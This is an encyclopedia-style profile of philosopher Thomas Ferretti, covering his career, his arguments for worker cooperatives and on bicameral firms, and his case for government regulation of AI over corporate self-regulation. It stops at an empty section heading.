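# Thomas Ferretti: career and work in business ethics and AI ethics

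## Where did Thomas Ferretti train, and what posts has he held?

Thomas Ferretti is a political philosopher and business ethicist from Canada who has also worked on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2020. He studied in Montreal and Louvain, held a postdoctoral fellowship in Toronto and London, and taught for five years at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). In 2023 he moved to the University of Greenwich in London, where he is Senior Lecturer in Ethics and Sustainable Business. He is not Tommaso Ferretti, who studies international strategy at the University of Ottawa.

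### Montreal and Louvain

Ferretti took a BA and an MA in philosophy at the University of Montreal, according to his University of Greenwich staff profile, *Dr Thomas Ferretti*, which is the fullest record of his career. Judging by the scholarships listed there, he did the master's from roughly 2009 to 2011. Canada's national research council for the social sciences and humanities gave him 17,500 Canadian dollars, and its Quebec counterpart then gave him 15,000. His first publication was a 2010 article in French on global justice, written with Peter Dietsch for the journal *Mouvements*.

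He then moved to Belgium for his doctorate at the French-speaking University of Louvain, which has gone by both UCL and UCLouvain and is unrelated to University College London. The Canadian council funded him again, with 80,000 dollars over 2011–15, and a Brussels scholarship added 36,000 euros over 2012–16. He turned down 60,000 dollars from Quebec.

He received his PhD in 2016. In his thesis, *Justice requires egalitarian organizations* (Ferretti, 2016), he argued that public institutions should promote worker cooperatives, which are firms that their workers own and govern. The first part tries to repair problems in a theory of justice, the second applies the repaired theory to organisations in general, and only the third discusses policies for cooperatives.

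Ferretti wrote his doctoral thesis at Louvain's institute of philosophy. The thesis record lists Jean-Michel Counet, Marc Fleurbaey, Simon Deakin, Geert Demuijnck and Axel Gosseries without separating advisers from committee members, so it is unclear from the record who supervised him. The group is mixed for a philosophy doctorate, as Fleurbaey is an economist, Deakin a specialist in labour and company law, and Demuijnck a business ethicist.

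### The Hoover Chair

In Louvain, Ferretti was based at the Hoover Chair of Economic and Social Ethics. A university chair is usually one professor's post, but this one is closer to a small research centre. According to UCLouvain's *Hoover Chair in Social and Economic Ethics*, the university created it in 1991, and it has a multidisciplinary, international team. The team is meant to bring ethical reflection into the research and teaching of the faculty that covers economics, politics, social science and communication, and to contribute to public debate on the ethical questions those subjects raise. The university invited Philippe Van Parijs, who holds doctorates in social science and philosophy, to set up the Chair. He directed it until 2016, according to UCLouvain's *Philippe Van Parijs*. Ferretti received his doctorate that year and later wrote the entry on Van Parijs for a French dictionary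 of inequality and social justice.

The Chair uses "economic and social ethics" in a broad sense. A recruitment notice, Calenda's *Academic position in Economic and Social Ethics* (2019), defines the field as political philosophy as a normative discipline, meaning one about how things ought to be. It covers all of social life and its institutions, with special emphasis on the economic side. The advertised post belonged to both the social science faculty and the institute of philosophy, and the university wanted someone who would work with economists, lawyers and sociologists. PhilJobs' *A full-time academic in Economic and social ethics* (2024), a later vacancy for which Gosseries was the contact, gives almost the same definition.

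Much of what the Chair does is hold discussions, some public and some not:

- The *Midis de l'éthique* are midday debates on current issues. The 220th, which appears in UCLouvain's *Midis de l'éthique antérieurs* (2026), took place in April 2026 and dealt with a Belgian reform that limits unemployment benefit to 24 months.
- The research seminar is the *Mardi intime de la Chaire Hoover*, or MICH, an "intimate Tuesday". One session in UCLouvain's *Archive des événements passés du site Chaire Hoover d'éthique économique et sociale* took up a single clause in the international covenant on economic and social rights.
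- Twice a year the Chair has also brought scholars together with the author of a forthcoming book to go through it chapter by chapter.

Ferretti's degree came through the philosophy institute, but there is good evidence that he trained at the Hoover Chair. *Thomas Ferretti*, his author page on the French-language journal platform Cairn.info, lists him as "Researcher and doctoral student at the Hoover Chair (UCL)". *Tom Malleson, After Occupy*, a book review he wrote in 2015, gives the Chair as his affiliation. The Chair also announced his successful defence on its news page, UCLouvain's *Actualités du site hoover* (2016).

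He has been an associate member since 2016. In 2021 he spoke at a Chair event marking fifty years of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and in 2023 he returned to the MICH seminar to present a paper on employee privacy.

### The vocabulary of his training

Ferretti learned to argue mostly in terms from the American philosopher Rawls, and he uses three of them often in his work.

**Liberal egalitarianism** is the family of theories, with Rawls at its centre, that combine strong individual freedoms with limits on economic inequality. Liberal egalitarians think a government may not trade away freedoms such as conscience, speech and association to make people richer. They also think large differences in income and wealth need a justification, above all to those who end up with least. They therefore disagree with libertarians, who would leave market outcomes mostly alone, and with anyone who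 would secure equality by cutting back basic freedoms.

Rawls used the term **basic structure** for a society's major institutions, such as its constitution, property law and markets, which shape people's life chances. If two equally able children are born, one to a family with property and one to a family without, inheritance law, school funding and the labour market will greatly affect how their lives go, though neither child chose any of these. Rawls therefore thought that questions of justice apply first to these institutions, rather than to the separate choices people make within them.

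The **division of moral labour** is the idea that public institutions are responsible for securing justice, while individuals and firms mainly uphold those institutions and follow their rules. Ferretti explains it in *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, where his examples of following the rules are voting, paying taxes and stopping at red lights. On this view, a nurse who does all three does not also have to work out whether the poorest people in the country benefit each time she buys a coat or accepts a pay rise. The state handles fair distribution through taxes, benefits and public services.

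The work is split this way because people in a free society disagree about how to live. Ferretti cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who sees the division as a strategy for accommodating diverse values. He also quotes Rawls, who thought that people can pursue their own aims knowing that elsewhere "the necessary corrections to preserve background justice are being made".

One worry is that often nobody makes those corrections. If the tax system is full of loopholes, the nurse seems to have less reason for a clear conscience. Ferretti accepts that obligations may change when governments are unfair, absent or ineffective, and he notes that Liam Murphy and Onora O'Neill have objected to the division. He still keeps it, and the title of his thesis already reflects it by assigning the duty to promote cooperatives to public institutions. A philosopher with a different training might have argued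 instead that the owners of firms should hand over their shares.

### Toronto and the LSE

After his doctorate, Ferretti held a postdoctoral fellowship from 2016 to 2018, which his Greenwich profile attributes to both the LSE and the University of Toronto. He seems to have spent one year at each. A biography from his London years, preserved in Coursalytics' *Thomas Ferretti*, places him in Toronto in 2016–17 and at the LSE from 2017. His funding is consistent with this, since Toronto's award of 45,000 Canadian dollars covered only the first year, while a Quebec scholarship of 60,000 covered both.

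He then taught in the LSE's Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method from 2018 to 2023. He lectured on the ethics of business and finance and on the ethics of AI. He also taught tutorials in decision theory (the formal study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain), public policy analysis and economic methodology, and supervised graduate dissertations. His writing from this period, listed on LSE Research Online's *Ferretti, Thomas* page, includes a 2018 review of a book on employers' power over workers, a 2021 blog post on AI, and two 2022 articles, one on how to measure freedom and one on AI regulation.

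In 2019 Ferretti completed the LSE's postgraduate certificate in higher education and became a Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a British professional recognition for university teachers. That year he was also highly commended, but did not win, in the category for sharing subject knowledge at the school's student-led teaching awards. In 2020 he won an LSE Excellence in Education Award. Heads of department recommend staff for these awards (LSE, 2021), and the school intends them to recognise excellent teaching as highly as excellent research.

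Ferretti also helped build the LSE's online masterclass on the ethics of AI. According to LSE's *Ethics of AI*, the course runs for three weeks, takes six to eight hours a week, costs £550 and has no prerequisites. It is for working professionals in government, business and civil society, including people in the technology industry. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the LSE, convenes it, and Ferretti is a contributor. A third colleague, Paola Romero, led the edition described in LSE's *Ethics of AI Masterclass 2023* (2023), using content by Vredenburgh and Ferretti.

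GetSmarter, the company that delivers the course, lists its three modules as AI and the state, AI and business, and AI and society. The module on the state uses democratic theory to examine legitimacy and transparency when public bodies rely on AI. The business module covers algorithmic bias and the ways AI can create inequalities of resources, opportunity and power. The course's practical cases include hiring and the supervision of employees. The module on society covers global governance, corporate social responsibility and decisions under risk. In July 2026 the LSE was still offering the masterclass and listing Ferretti as a Fellow in its philosophy department, a title about three years out of date.

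He convened two public lectures on related subjects. The first, held online on 23 May 2022, started from the observation that judges already use risk-assessment algorithms in decisions about bail and parole, public administrations use AI to allocate services, and social media platforms use it to moderate content (LSE, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, 2022). Ferretti asked Etienne Brown, Jocelyn Maclure, Zeynep Pamuk and Annette Zimmermann, who all work on politics, ethics or technology, who should choose the principles that govern such systems. He also asked whether citizens can scrutinise a public decision that comes from a "black box", an algorithm whose workings nobody can readily inspect. Maclure had also been president of the Quebec government's ethics commission on science and technology.

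The other lecture, on 6 March 2023, was about privacy. Ferretti chaired the discussion between Orla Lynskey, a specialist in data protection law; Elin Palm, who studies surveillance in workplaces and migration governance; and his LSE colleague Alex Voorhoeve. The outline in LSE's *The Future of Privacy* (2023) challenges the common assumption that a company or government may process personal data once the person concerned agrees. Consent may sometimes be unnecessary, for instance where the purpose is to prevent fraud or protect national security. It may also be insufficient, because one person's data can reveal things about others who never agreed, and because everyone can end up with less privacy than they wanted if each person gives up a little for a small convenience. In such cases, the decision may have to be collective. The examples included wearable devices for employees, a topic close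 to Ferretti's own research.

The LSE billed Ferretti as Guest Lecturer for the 2022 event and as Fellow in Philosophy for the 2023 event. He left within a few months of the second event. LSE's *Thomas Ferretti the ethics and politics of artificial intelligence* (2023), a notice dated 25 July, describes him as a "former LSE Philosophy Fellow".

### Greenwich

Ferretti is Senior Lecturer in Ethics and Sustainable Business at the University of Greenwich, according to his university profile. His author note for Justice Everywhere gives his title as Lecturer, the junior grade in most British universities, so he most likely joined as Lecturer in 2023 and was promoted later.

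The move took him from a philosophy department to a business school, where he leads a module called Ethics and Global Corporate Citizenship. "Corporate citizenship" is the management term for a firm's responsibilities to the societies it operates in. He also supervises MBA and doctoral dissertations and speaks on Help to Grow, a government-backed management course for people who run small businesses.

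He has also helped design two new programmes as co-leader: an executive MBA, which is a business degree for experienced managers, and a higher apprenticeship that senior leaders take while staying in their jobs. Many of these students decide whom to hire, and some will choose software to monitor staff. Ferretti has been developing a module for the school on the ethics of AI in business, alongside a research project on ethical guidelines for AI in the workplace.

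## What did he argue about justice and the ownership of firms?

In his thesis, Ferretti argued that public institutions should promote worker cooperatives. In separate papers over about ten years, he has taken up three difficult questions this raises: whether cooperatives can work outside a few small workshops, when a government may push firms towards them, and how much pay it is worth giving up for workers to have more power.

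### Mondragon

In 2014 Ferretti spent a month at Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, and wrote about it in *Mondragon in five points* (2015), an article for the British journal *Renewal*. The first cooperative dates from 1956, and by 2014 there were 103, with a combined turnover of about €12 billion. They made car parts and furniture, and ran a bank, a supermarket chain and a university.

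Each worker-member has one vote in a general assembly, which meets once a year and elects a governing council. The council sets wages and policy and appoints the managers, who may speak at its meetings but cannot vote. Workers also elect a social council, department by department, which works like an in-house union. Managers may not sit on it.

Ferretti thinks this structure has clear benefits for members. The highest-paid earn at most six times as much as the lowest-paid, a limit the members set themselves (it was originally three times). When sales fall, members can vote to cut everyone's hours or pay instead of dismissing people, and if a cooperative has to close, the group retrains its members and moves them to another. Members also have some say in how their cooperative is run, though he acknowledges that managers remain influential and that about 30% of workers say they feel uninvolved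 in decisions.

Worker cooperatives have difficulty raising money because investors usually want profits and control in return for their capital, and a cooperative reserves both for its workers. Mondragon addresses this with individual capital accounts. A new member pays an entry share of about €15,000, often over 18 to 36 months. Each year, 10% of profit goes to community projects, about half goes into a reserve, and the remaining roughly 40% goes into members' accounts according to their pay and hours. Members cannot withdraw this money until they leave or retire, so in effect they are making the firm a long-term loan. They also cannot sell their shares to outsiders, which stops one generation of workers from selling the cooperative for their own gain and turning it into an ordinary company.

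Critics say that workers who own their firm concentrate too much of their financial risk in one company. Ferretti replies that members earn a normal wage, can save it wherever they like, and receive the profits on top. This reply works well for the profits but less well for the entry share, which members buy with their own money.

He also responds to the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who thinks cooperatives are rare partly because workers disagree more than shareholders do, which makes their decisions slow and expensive. Ferretti accepts that there is such a cost, but he thinks elected councils reduce it and that cooperatives recover the rest because workers who share in the profits are better motivated and need less supervision. He relies on Tom Malleson's survey of the research, which found cooperatives about as productive as conventional firms.

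Ferretti is less confident about foreign competition. Rival companies can pay less, dismiss people or move production abroad. Mondragon responded by setting up and buying conventional companies whose employees are not members. In 1990 the group had about 25,000 workers, most of them members. By 2010 it had 80,000, of whom only 35,000 (about 44%) were members. Ferretti says it is a caricature to claim that the cooperatives have become a club of capitalists, since the share of workers with full rights is still higher than in any ordinary firm. He also points to a plan to bring members back to at least 70% of the workforce by 2016, an ambitious target that would have required about 21,000 new members at the group's 2010 size.

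Solidarity between the cooperatives also has limits. Ferretti describes how members of the group's other cooperatives took pay cuts to support Fagor, its appliance maker. The cuts did not save the company, and Global Dialogue's *The Mondragon Cooperatives* (2016) lists the flagship's bankruptcy among the group's challenges.

Ferretti suggests that governments offer tax breaks, subsidise workers who want to buy a firm threatened with closure, and perhaps set up a public bank that lends to cooperatives. Under his proposal, a cooperative that takes public support might have to keep a social council and limit its number of non-members. He also wants tougher labour and tax rules for all firms, because he thinks conventional companies often compete by leaving others to pay their costs, for example when they dismiss workers and the state pays the unemployment benefit.

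This argument assumes that a "property-owning democracy" is worth having and that cooperatives serve that goal. Ferretti acknowledges both assumptions and says they are controversial. He takes the term from Rawls and the economist James Meade, who used it for a society that spreads capital and skills widely instead of relying only on redistribution afterwards. The article is best read as evidence that a large cooperative group can survive in a market. It cannot show that most cooperatives would, because it covers one unusually successful group.

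### Should Uber become a cooperative?

Five years later he turned to companies that were changing work quickly and had no tradition of worker ownership. Ferretti (2020), in *A Liberal Egalitarian Perspective on the Platform Economy*, asked whether governments should soften the effects of firms like Uber or change who owns and runs them. He gives a short version of the argument in Justice Everywhere's *Should Uber Become a Worker Cooperative?*

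He begins by distinguishing two kinds of business that people often group together as the "sharing economy". Zipcar, which rents cars to members by the hour, is a club. Members share a pool of cars instead of owning one, and software makes sharing easy enough for the pool to serve more people at a lower price per person. Uber is a platform, which creates a market between drivers and passengers. Software makes finding and checking contractors so cheap that a firm can hire them for work it would once have given to employees.

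Ferretti thinks clubs are mostly good for poorer people because they make things cheaper. A government might subsidise membership or pay for service points in poor neighbourhoods, but it has little reason to care who owns the club. Platforms worry him more because they can replace good jobs with precarious ones and pass the risk of a quiet week from the firm to the driver. Some workers have to change occupation, which is costly, and the new arrangements disrupt existing regulations and social protections.

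The government could respond with redistributive taxes, retraining, and social insurance that covers contractors, which Ferretti calls a mitigating strategy. It could also add an organisational strategy and try to change the platforms themselves. He argues that mitigation may not be enough for platforms, and suggests subsidising cooperative platforms run by contractors and users, and making reputations portable. A driver with thousands of good reviews on Uber has to start from nothing on a rival app, which helps the biggest platform stay the biggest. If drivers could take their reviews with them, a cooperative would have a better chance of recruiting them.

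As a liberal, Ferretti presumes that people should be free to set up the businesses they want, so he needs a special justification for the more intrusive policies. The case for intervening in ownership would be weak if taxes and benefits could do as much for the worst-off, or if promoting cooperatives turned out to be inefficient. He outlines what a justification would have to show, but much still depends on evidence about how cooperative platforms perform.

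Some of that evidence is theoretical and points both ways. In *A simple comparative model of worker-managed and capital-managed digital platforms*, Belloc (2024) showed that worker-run platforms may have lower costs and make better use of network effects, which make a platform more useful as more people join. But outside capital costs them more, and investor-owned rivals can use that advantage to pay higher wages. This supports Ferretti's case for subsidies. It also means a driver may have to choose between better pay at one company and a vote at another, and a government that wants to help the worst-off needs a way to compare the two.

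### Weighing pay against power

That comparison is an example of a known gap in Rawls's theory. Rawls thought economic inequalities were just only if they worked to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He identified the worst-off by their shares of "social primary goods", which are things anyone would want whatever their plans in life. They include basic liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, the powers that come with a job or office, and the social conditions for self-respect. Basic liberties take priority, but anyone adding up the other goods must first decide how much weight to give each, which is known as the indexing problem.

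Suppose group A has an income of 10 and powers of 4, while group B has an income of 6 and powers of 7. If both goods count equally, A scores 14 and B scores 13, so B is worse off. If powers count double, A scores 18 and B scores 20, so A is worse off. The order switches once a unit of power is worth more than one and a third units of income. The weight given to powers therefore changes which group the government would help, even though neither group's situation has changed.

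Rawls knew about the problem but did little to solve it. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2022), in *The Indexing Problem*, complains that Rawls glosses over it by telling us to rely on intuition, and that his treatment of it is arbitrary. This is a serious complaint, because Rawls hoped to replace many such moral judgements with a question about what it would be prudent to choose.

Ferretti had been working on the problem since at least November 2017, when he gave a talk on it at the LSE. In the published article, *Measuring freedom* (Ferretti 2022), he treats the primary goods as the means to freedom and asks which combination gives the least well-off the most of it. He separates the theoretical question of when it is acceptable to trade one good for another, and at what rate, from the practical question of which trades a society can actually make. We might decide, for instance, that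 a large pay rise would compensate workers for having no say over their schedules, and then find that no workable set of institutions delivers the pay rise.

As a solution, he proposes that maximising the freedom of the least well-off probably means giving them access to a social position with a balanced combination of primary goods. An invented formula shows how balance could matter. If freedom were income multiplied by powers, group A would score 40, while a position with 7 of each would score 49, although both total 14. Someone with plenty of money and almost no control over their working life, or the reverse, would gain by trading some of what they have plenty of for more of what they lack.

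Ferretti presents this as a path towards a solution. It rests on assumptions he considers plausible about how different social regimes work, and he says it needs more empirical research. "Balanced" is also rather vague, so people could accept it and still disagree about whether a given job qualifies. The conclusion still matters for his work on firms because, if it is right, a generous benefit system would not fully make up for a working life without power. Governments would then have a reason to consider how power is shared within firms as well as how income is distributed.

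### Power at work and the bicameral firm

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made the best-known recent case for examining how firms work internally in her book *Private Government*. She argues that employers govern their workers, often with sweeping authority and little accountability, and that we overlook this because we use the word "government" only for the state. Ferretti reviewed the book in *Economics & Philosophy* in 2018 and later named Anderson among the philosophers who had renewed interest in how firms work. Her argument makes it natural to judge employers' power by the public standards we apply to state power, such as whether the people subject to it can hold it to account.

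Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist and political scientist at Louvain, goes further and proposes a parliament for the firm. In *Democratizing the Corporation*, Ferreras (2023) observes that people who are equal citizens outside work become subordinates at work. She calls workers "labor investors" because they put time and effort into a firm as shareholders put in money, yet only shareholders have the right to govern it. The term also covers some contractors, including many who work through platforms.

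She bases her proposal on the history of two-chamber parliaments. In Britain, the lords could no longer rule alone once the House of Commons sat alongside the House of Lords. In a **bicameral firm**, workers would elect one chamber and investors the other. Top managers would need a majority in both chambers to take office, and their business plan, including wages and the return to investors, would also need a majority in both.

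This differs from codetermination, the German system in which workers elect half the supervisory board of a large company. The shareholders' side chooses the chair, who breaks ties, so Ferreras follows the legal scholar Franz Gamillscheg in calling it "false parity". On a board of ten shareholder and ten worker representatives, the shareholders can win without any worker's vote. If the same twenty people sat in two chambers, any decision would need votes from at least six of the ten workers.

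| Form of firm | Who governs | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned company | A board that shareholders elect | A majority of the board |
| German codetermination | One board, half from each side | A majority, with the shareholders' chair breaking ties |
| Bicameral firm | A workers' chamber and an investors' chamber | A majority in each chamber |
| Worker cooperative | Workers and the council they elect | A majority of the workers or their council |

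Ferretti and Axel Gosseries, his colleague from the Hoover Chair, wrote a reply titled *Are Bicameral Firms Preferable to Codetermination or Worker Cooperatives?* (2024). They argue that the similarity between firms and states is not enough to show that firms should be democratic too, because democratising firms has drawbacks. It restricts negative freedom, or freedom from interference, since a law requiring two chambers would stop people from agreeing to run a business in some other way. It may also make firms less productive. The benefits have to outweigh both drawbacks.

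They look for three benefits: less domination and more equal bargaining power, better deliberation, and better use of what people in the firm know. They judge bicameralism weak on the first two. Their reason on domination is probably that investors would keep a veto over everything and could still threaten to take their money elsewhere, whereas workers in a cooperative face no such owner. This is a convincing reason to rank bicameralism below cooperatives, but it is harder to see how bicameralism could do worse than German codetermination, where workers have no veto at all.

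They may worry that deliberation would suffer because two chambers, each answerable to its own side, would bargain instead of trying to persuade each other. Ferreras has a partial answer, because she wants the chambers to meet together as a rule so that each hears the other's reasons. The third benefit is easier to credit to bicameralism, since workers often know things about production and customers that a shareholders' board does not, and a chamber of their own would let them use that knowledge.

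Ferretti and Gosseries then turn to economic costs, with an argument that recalls Hansmann's worry about cooperatives. Workers already disagree among themselves, and a bicameral firm adds investors with different aims, so decisions may cost more to reach. Investors may charge more for their capital if workers can block their plans. It may also be harder to supervise managers when they answer to both groups.

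Deadlock is the most obvious risk. Marc Fleurbaey (2023) also raises it in *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory*, along with the difficulty of defining good management once shareholder profit is no longer the test. Ferreras thinks deadlock would rarely last, because workers and investors both lose money if their firm stops working, while members of the United States Congress are still paid when the government shuts down.

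Ferreras's best reply to Ferretti and Gosseries is probably that the bicameral firm is a step toward cooperatives, which she admires, rather than an alternative to them. Workers can rarely afford to buy a large company outright, and many investors do not want to leave. With two chambers, workers could learn to govern while the investors stay, and buy them out later. If so, it is no great objection that a finished cooperative would be better. But the step must still do enough good to justify the disruption, and Ferretti and Gosseries can fairly ask why codetermination, which already exists and is less disruptive, would not do as a first step. Ferreras would say that codetermination leaves shareholders in charge.

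Jason Spicer, who studies alternative forms of business at the City University of New York, reviewed the debate in *Corporate Democracy and the Role of Worker Co-Governance*, published in New Labor Forum. He calls Ferretti and Gosseries's chapter "perhaps the best of the volume" and reads it as concluding that bicameralism offers less benefit at greater economic and political cost. He would still like firms to try it. He complains that the book pays too little attention to other options, including firms with a third chamber for communities or the environment, since worker-controlled firms do not always act in the interests of outsiders.

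Spicer also points to a problem that Max Krahé raises in the same book. A firm that adopted two chambers on its own would face pressure to change back, because investor-owned competitors could undercut it. Ferretti had seen Mondragon under the same kind of pressure in 2014. Ferreras's answer is for governments to require bicameralism by law, which would restrict negative freedom the most.

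## How did he come to write on AI, and why does he put government regulation first?

Ferretti began working on AI at the LSE, about three years before he moved to Greenwich. In 2020 he published his paper on platforms such as Uber and gave a talk called "An institutionalist approach to AI ethics" at the LSE's Probe Seminar. The talk is the earliest on AI listed in his University of Greenwich profile.

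In 2021 he presented both papers at the University of Manchester's MANCEPT workshops, the platform paper in a workshop on non-standard work and the AI paper in one on governing AI. He also commented on other scholars' papers on machine learning and on algorithmic management, in which software assigns and supervises work, and wrote two blog posts on AI. The article based on the AI talk appeared online in 2021 and then in the 2022 volume of the journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics*.

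Ferretti says in his profile that he wants to apply ethical theory, political philosophy and social science to the governance of business and new technologies. He does not say why he turned to AI. Most likely, he did so because it was close to his earlier work, since platforms run on software and he had already asked in the platform paper what governments should do about a technology's effects on workers. AI also gave him a new way to test a theory he already held. In his Justice Everywhere post about the article, he says it could interest philosophers investigating the scope of the institutionalist view.

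### Power and legitimacy

The other post, *The Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in LSE Business Review on 14 July 2021, according to LSE Research Online. Ferretti starts with the idea that technology is a kind of knowledge, and that knowledge is neutral until someone uses it. For example, the same calculus can help launch a climate satellite or aim a missile in an unjust war.

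Instead of relying on this idea, he emphasizes that knowledge increases power. People who have AI can do things that others cannot, and if those who are already powerful get it first, existing imbalances grow. He thinks such power needs legitimacy. Citizens disagree about how anyone should use AI, so the principles for its use should come from procedures that everyone could accept.

His examples of such procedures are UNESCO's consultations, the Montreal Declaration (a set of principles for responsible AI) and government initiatives in Britain, Canada and Europe. Calling these procedures "legitimate" overstates their strength. Consultations on AI may be a good way to prepare a law, but they are a poor substitute for one because the participants are rarely a cross-section of the public and voters cannot remove them.

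In the post, Ferretti says there is "some unwarranted alarmism" about automation and jobs, because automation lowers prices and customers then spend more on other things, which creates work elsewhere. This has been true for over a century, but only because people could do the new work better or more cheaply than machines. The argument would be less reassuring if AI could also do much of the new work. Ferretti accepts that automation always creates losers, and he wants governments to help them with unemployment benefits, retraining and public investment.

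### Three arguments for government

In *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, Ferretti (2021) applied the division of moral labour to companies that build or use AI. He calls for an **institutionalist approach**, which means looking first to public institutions for solutions. He prefers **hard regulation** (law that a government can enforce) to **self-regulation** (rules that firms or industries write for themselves and follow voluntarily). He has three arguments for this, and in his blog post he connects each to a problem in AI.

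The argument from legitimacy is about who should choose the rules. Facebook filters every post and picture through neural networks, which help decide whether to show it or remove it as terrorist propaganda, fake news, harassment or hate speech. Some removals are easy to defend, but people disagree about where harsh criticism ends and hate speech begins, and Facebook is large enough to silence or amplify opinions on an enormous scale. Ferretti concludes that the principles of moderation should "perhaps" come from a legitimate decision procedure. Governments can make controversial decisions democratically, and he thinks they are also better placed to secure publicity, transparency and accountability.

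His "perhaps" is sensible, because speech is a difficult case for this argument. Liberals want to protect speech partly from governments, and an elected majority may want to silence its critics. Ferretti's argument would need constitutional limits on what a legislature could order Facebook to remove. With those limits, it is much stronger, because a company sets its own moderation rules without a democratic vote or constitutional limits.

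The argument from stability is about whether companies will follow the rules once they are chosen. Ferretti's example is privacy, which AI can threaten by making it easier to exploit large sets of sensitive data such as medical records. A company may sincerely promise not to exploit such data, but it can lose money by keeping that promise when its rivals haven't made one. In the following invented example, two firms compete, and the numbers are the first firm's profits.

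| What the first firm does | Its rival protects data | Its rival sells data |
|---|---|---|
| Protects data | 10 | 6 |
| Sells data, no law | 13 | 8 |
| Sells data and pays a fine of 4 | 9 | 4 |

Without a law, the first firm earns more by selling data whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both sell and earn 8, although both would earn 10 if they protected their customers. A fine of 4 makes protection the better choice in either case. But if the regulator catches only half of offenders, the average penalty is 2, and selling earns more again. Hard regulation therefore produces stable compliance only when a government enforces it well.

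Ferretti also says that governments have "safer coercive mechanisms". He probably means that a company can appeal against a regulator's fine in court but has no such protection against a boycott or blacklist organised by competitors.

His argument from efficiency is about coordination, and the example is AI's effect on the distribution of income. Suppose several employers in a region automate their call centres in the same year. Each could retrain the people it dismisses, but none knows how many the others are dismissing or which jobs will be available, so they might all train people for the same few vacancies. A government can collect this information, plan across the whole region and fund the retraining through taxes. Ferretti warns that private efforts would "delay justice at best and sustain injustice at worst".

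This argument is the most open to dispute because it depends on how capable governments are. In a 2018 talk, *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, Leung argued that companies are better suited than governments to solve collective action problems in AI and have the right incentives to do so. Her view is more plausible for technical problems among a few developers, who may understand each other's systems better than any ministry does, but much less so for unemployment, because an AI company has no power to tax people who gain from automation and pay those who lose.

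### What firms should do

From these arguments Ferretti derives an order of priorities for companies. Where adequate regulation exists, they should obey it. Where it does not, their priority should be to help governments create it, and he describes three ways to do that:

- They can work to make governments more legitimate where legitimacy is lacking.
- They can support the rapid adoption of binding laws, so that the whole industry has to comply.
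- They can give lawmakers the information they need to update the rules.

He calls this the first-best strategy. Self-regulation is second-best, and it becomes permissible only when the first-best strategy is not possible.

If a company sells software that scores job applicants in a country with no rules on testing such software for bias, Ferretti would want it to start by explaining to the legislature how the software can fail and supporting a testing requirement that also binds its competitors. Many people would say it should write a good code of ethics. An industry that already has a sound voluntary standard could ask the government to make it compulsory.

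A law may take years, and applicants will be using the software next week. It is less clear what the company should do in the meantime. Ferretti is better read as ranking a company's efforts than as forbidding some of them. On this reading, the company may test its software now, as long as this does not become a reason to stop pressing for a law. If self-regulation were permissible only when helping the government is impossible, the company would seem to have no permission to test while it waits, which cannot be right. Ferretti himself says that businesses seem to have no choice but to regulate themselves until the law catches up.

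Even on that reading, Ferretti is stricter than some other critics of corporate ethics. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), for instance, welcomes self-regulation where a public agency is unlikely to be effective and the industry's own rules would bring real improvements. Ferretti would agree that self-regulation can be useful in such a case, but he would still ask why the agency is ineffective and whether the company could help fix that.

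### "In principle (if not yet in practice)"

Ferretti says that governments are in many cases the best instruments for ethical AI "in principle (if not yet in practice)". He means that governments can have democratic authority, enforcement powers and an overview of the whole economy, even though many currently lack these or use them badly. The weakness of a regulator therefore doesn't prove him wrong, though it is a reason to improve the regulator.

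The qualification makes his view more realistic, but also harder to test. If every bad government counts as one that has not yet reached its potential, no regulatory failure could be evidence against his view. He also risks comparing governments at their best with companies as they are, when a fair comparison would imagine both at their best.

The argument from legitimacy holds up fairly well in that comparison, because even a wise and generous company has no mandate from the people whose posts it removes. The argument from stability partly holds up, since well-meaning companies would break fewer promises but still worry about less scrupulous rivals. The argument from efficiency is doubtful, because a group of very well-run companies might coordinate better than a government on some technical matters.

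### Murphy and O'Neill

Liam Murphy, an American legal and political philosopher, rejects the idea that institutions and people answer to different basic principles of justice. He thinks that if justice requires reducing poverty, for example, everyone shares that goal, and institutions are usually the best means of reaching it. When they are not, people should use other means. A rich person in an unjust country might do far more good by giving money to the poor than by campaigning for a better tax system, and Murphy finds it hard to see why the campaign should come first.

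The same problem arises for AI companies. A company might have a million pounds to spend either on fixing its own product, which would certainly protect 2 million users, or on supporting a law that would protect 50 million people. If the company's support has a 10% chance of getting the law passed, the expected benefit is 5 million people protected, and supporting the law is the better choice. If the chance is 2%, the expected benefit is only 1 million, and the company should fix its product. Someone who agrees with Murphy can choose whichever option has the higher expected benefit. Ferretti gives priority to the law in both cases, unless a 2% chance is so low that he would call the first-best strategy impossible.

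In his blog post, Ferretti does not answer Murphy separately, but says that the three arguments for a division of moral labour "remain convincing" despite the objections. Two of them do not contradict Murphy, who could agree that governments are often better at enforcement and coordination and still want to check each time. The third, legitimacy, is Ferretti's best reply to Murphy. If people reasonably disagree about what justice requires, a company that imposes its own answer on millions of users does something questionable even when the results are good. But this argument works only for controversial decisions, not for ones like fixing a security flaw.

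The philosopher Onora O'Neill starts from the fact that many states are too weak or unjust to secure justice. She distinguishes primary agents of justice, which can decide how a society will put justice into practice and assign tasks to others, from secondary agents, which mostly comply. States usually have the primary role and companies the secondary one. But where a state fails, a large company may have more money, staff and knowledge than the government, and it would be odd to say its only duty is to obey the law.

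Ferretti concedes much of this. He says companies should do more than follow the law where governments fail. He differs from O'Neill mainly in wanting companies to begin by repairing the institutions. Nien-hê Hsieh, a business ethicist whose 2009 article PhilArchive lists among the works Ferretti cites, takes a similar view. Hsieh argues that multinational companies have a responsibility to promote well-ordered institutions in host countries that lack them, and he bases this on the duty not to cause harm.

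The advice is hardest to follow where the government is unjust rather than merely weak. An authoritarian state may want a social media company to share its expertise in content moderation, and the company should refuse. Ferretti can say that making the government more legitimate comes first, but a foreign company usually has little power to do that, and local people may reasonably question its right to try. In such a country, the second-best strategy may be the only option for a long time.

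### When helping becomes capture

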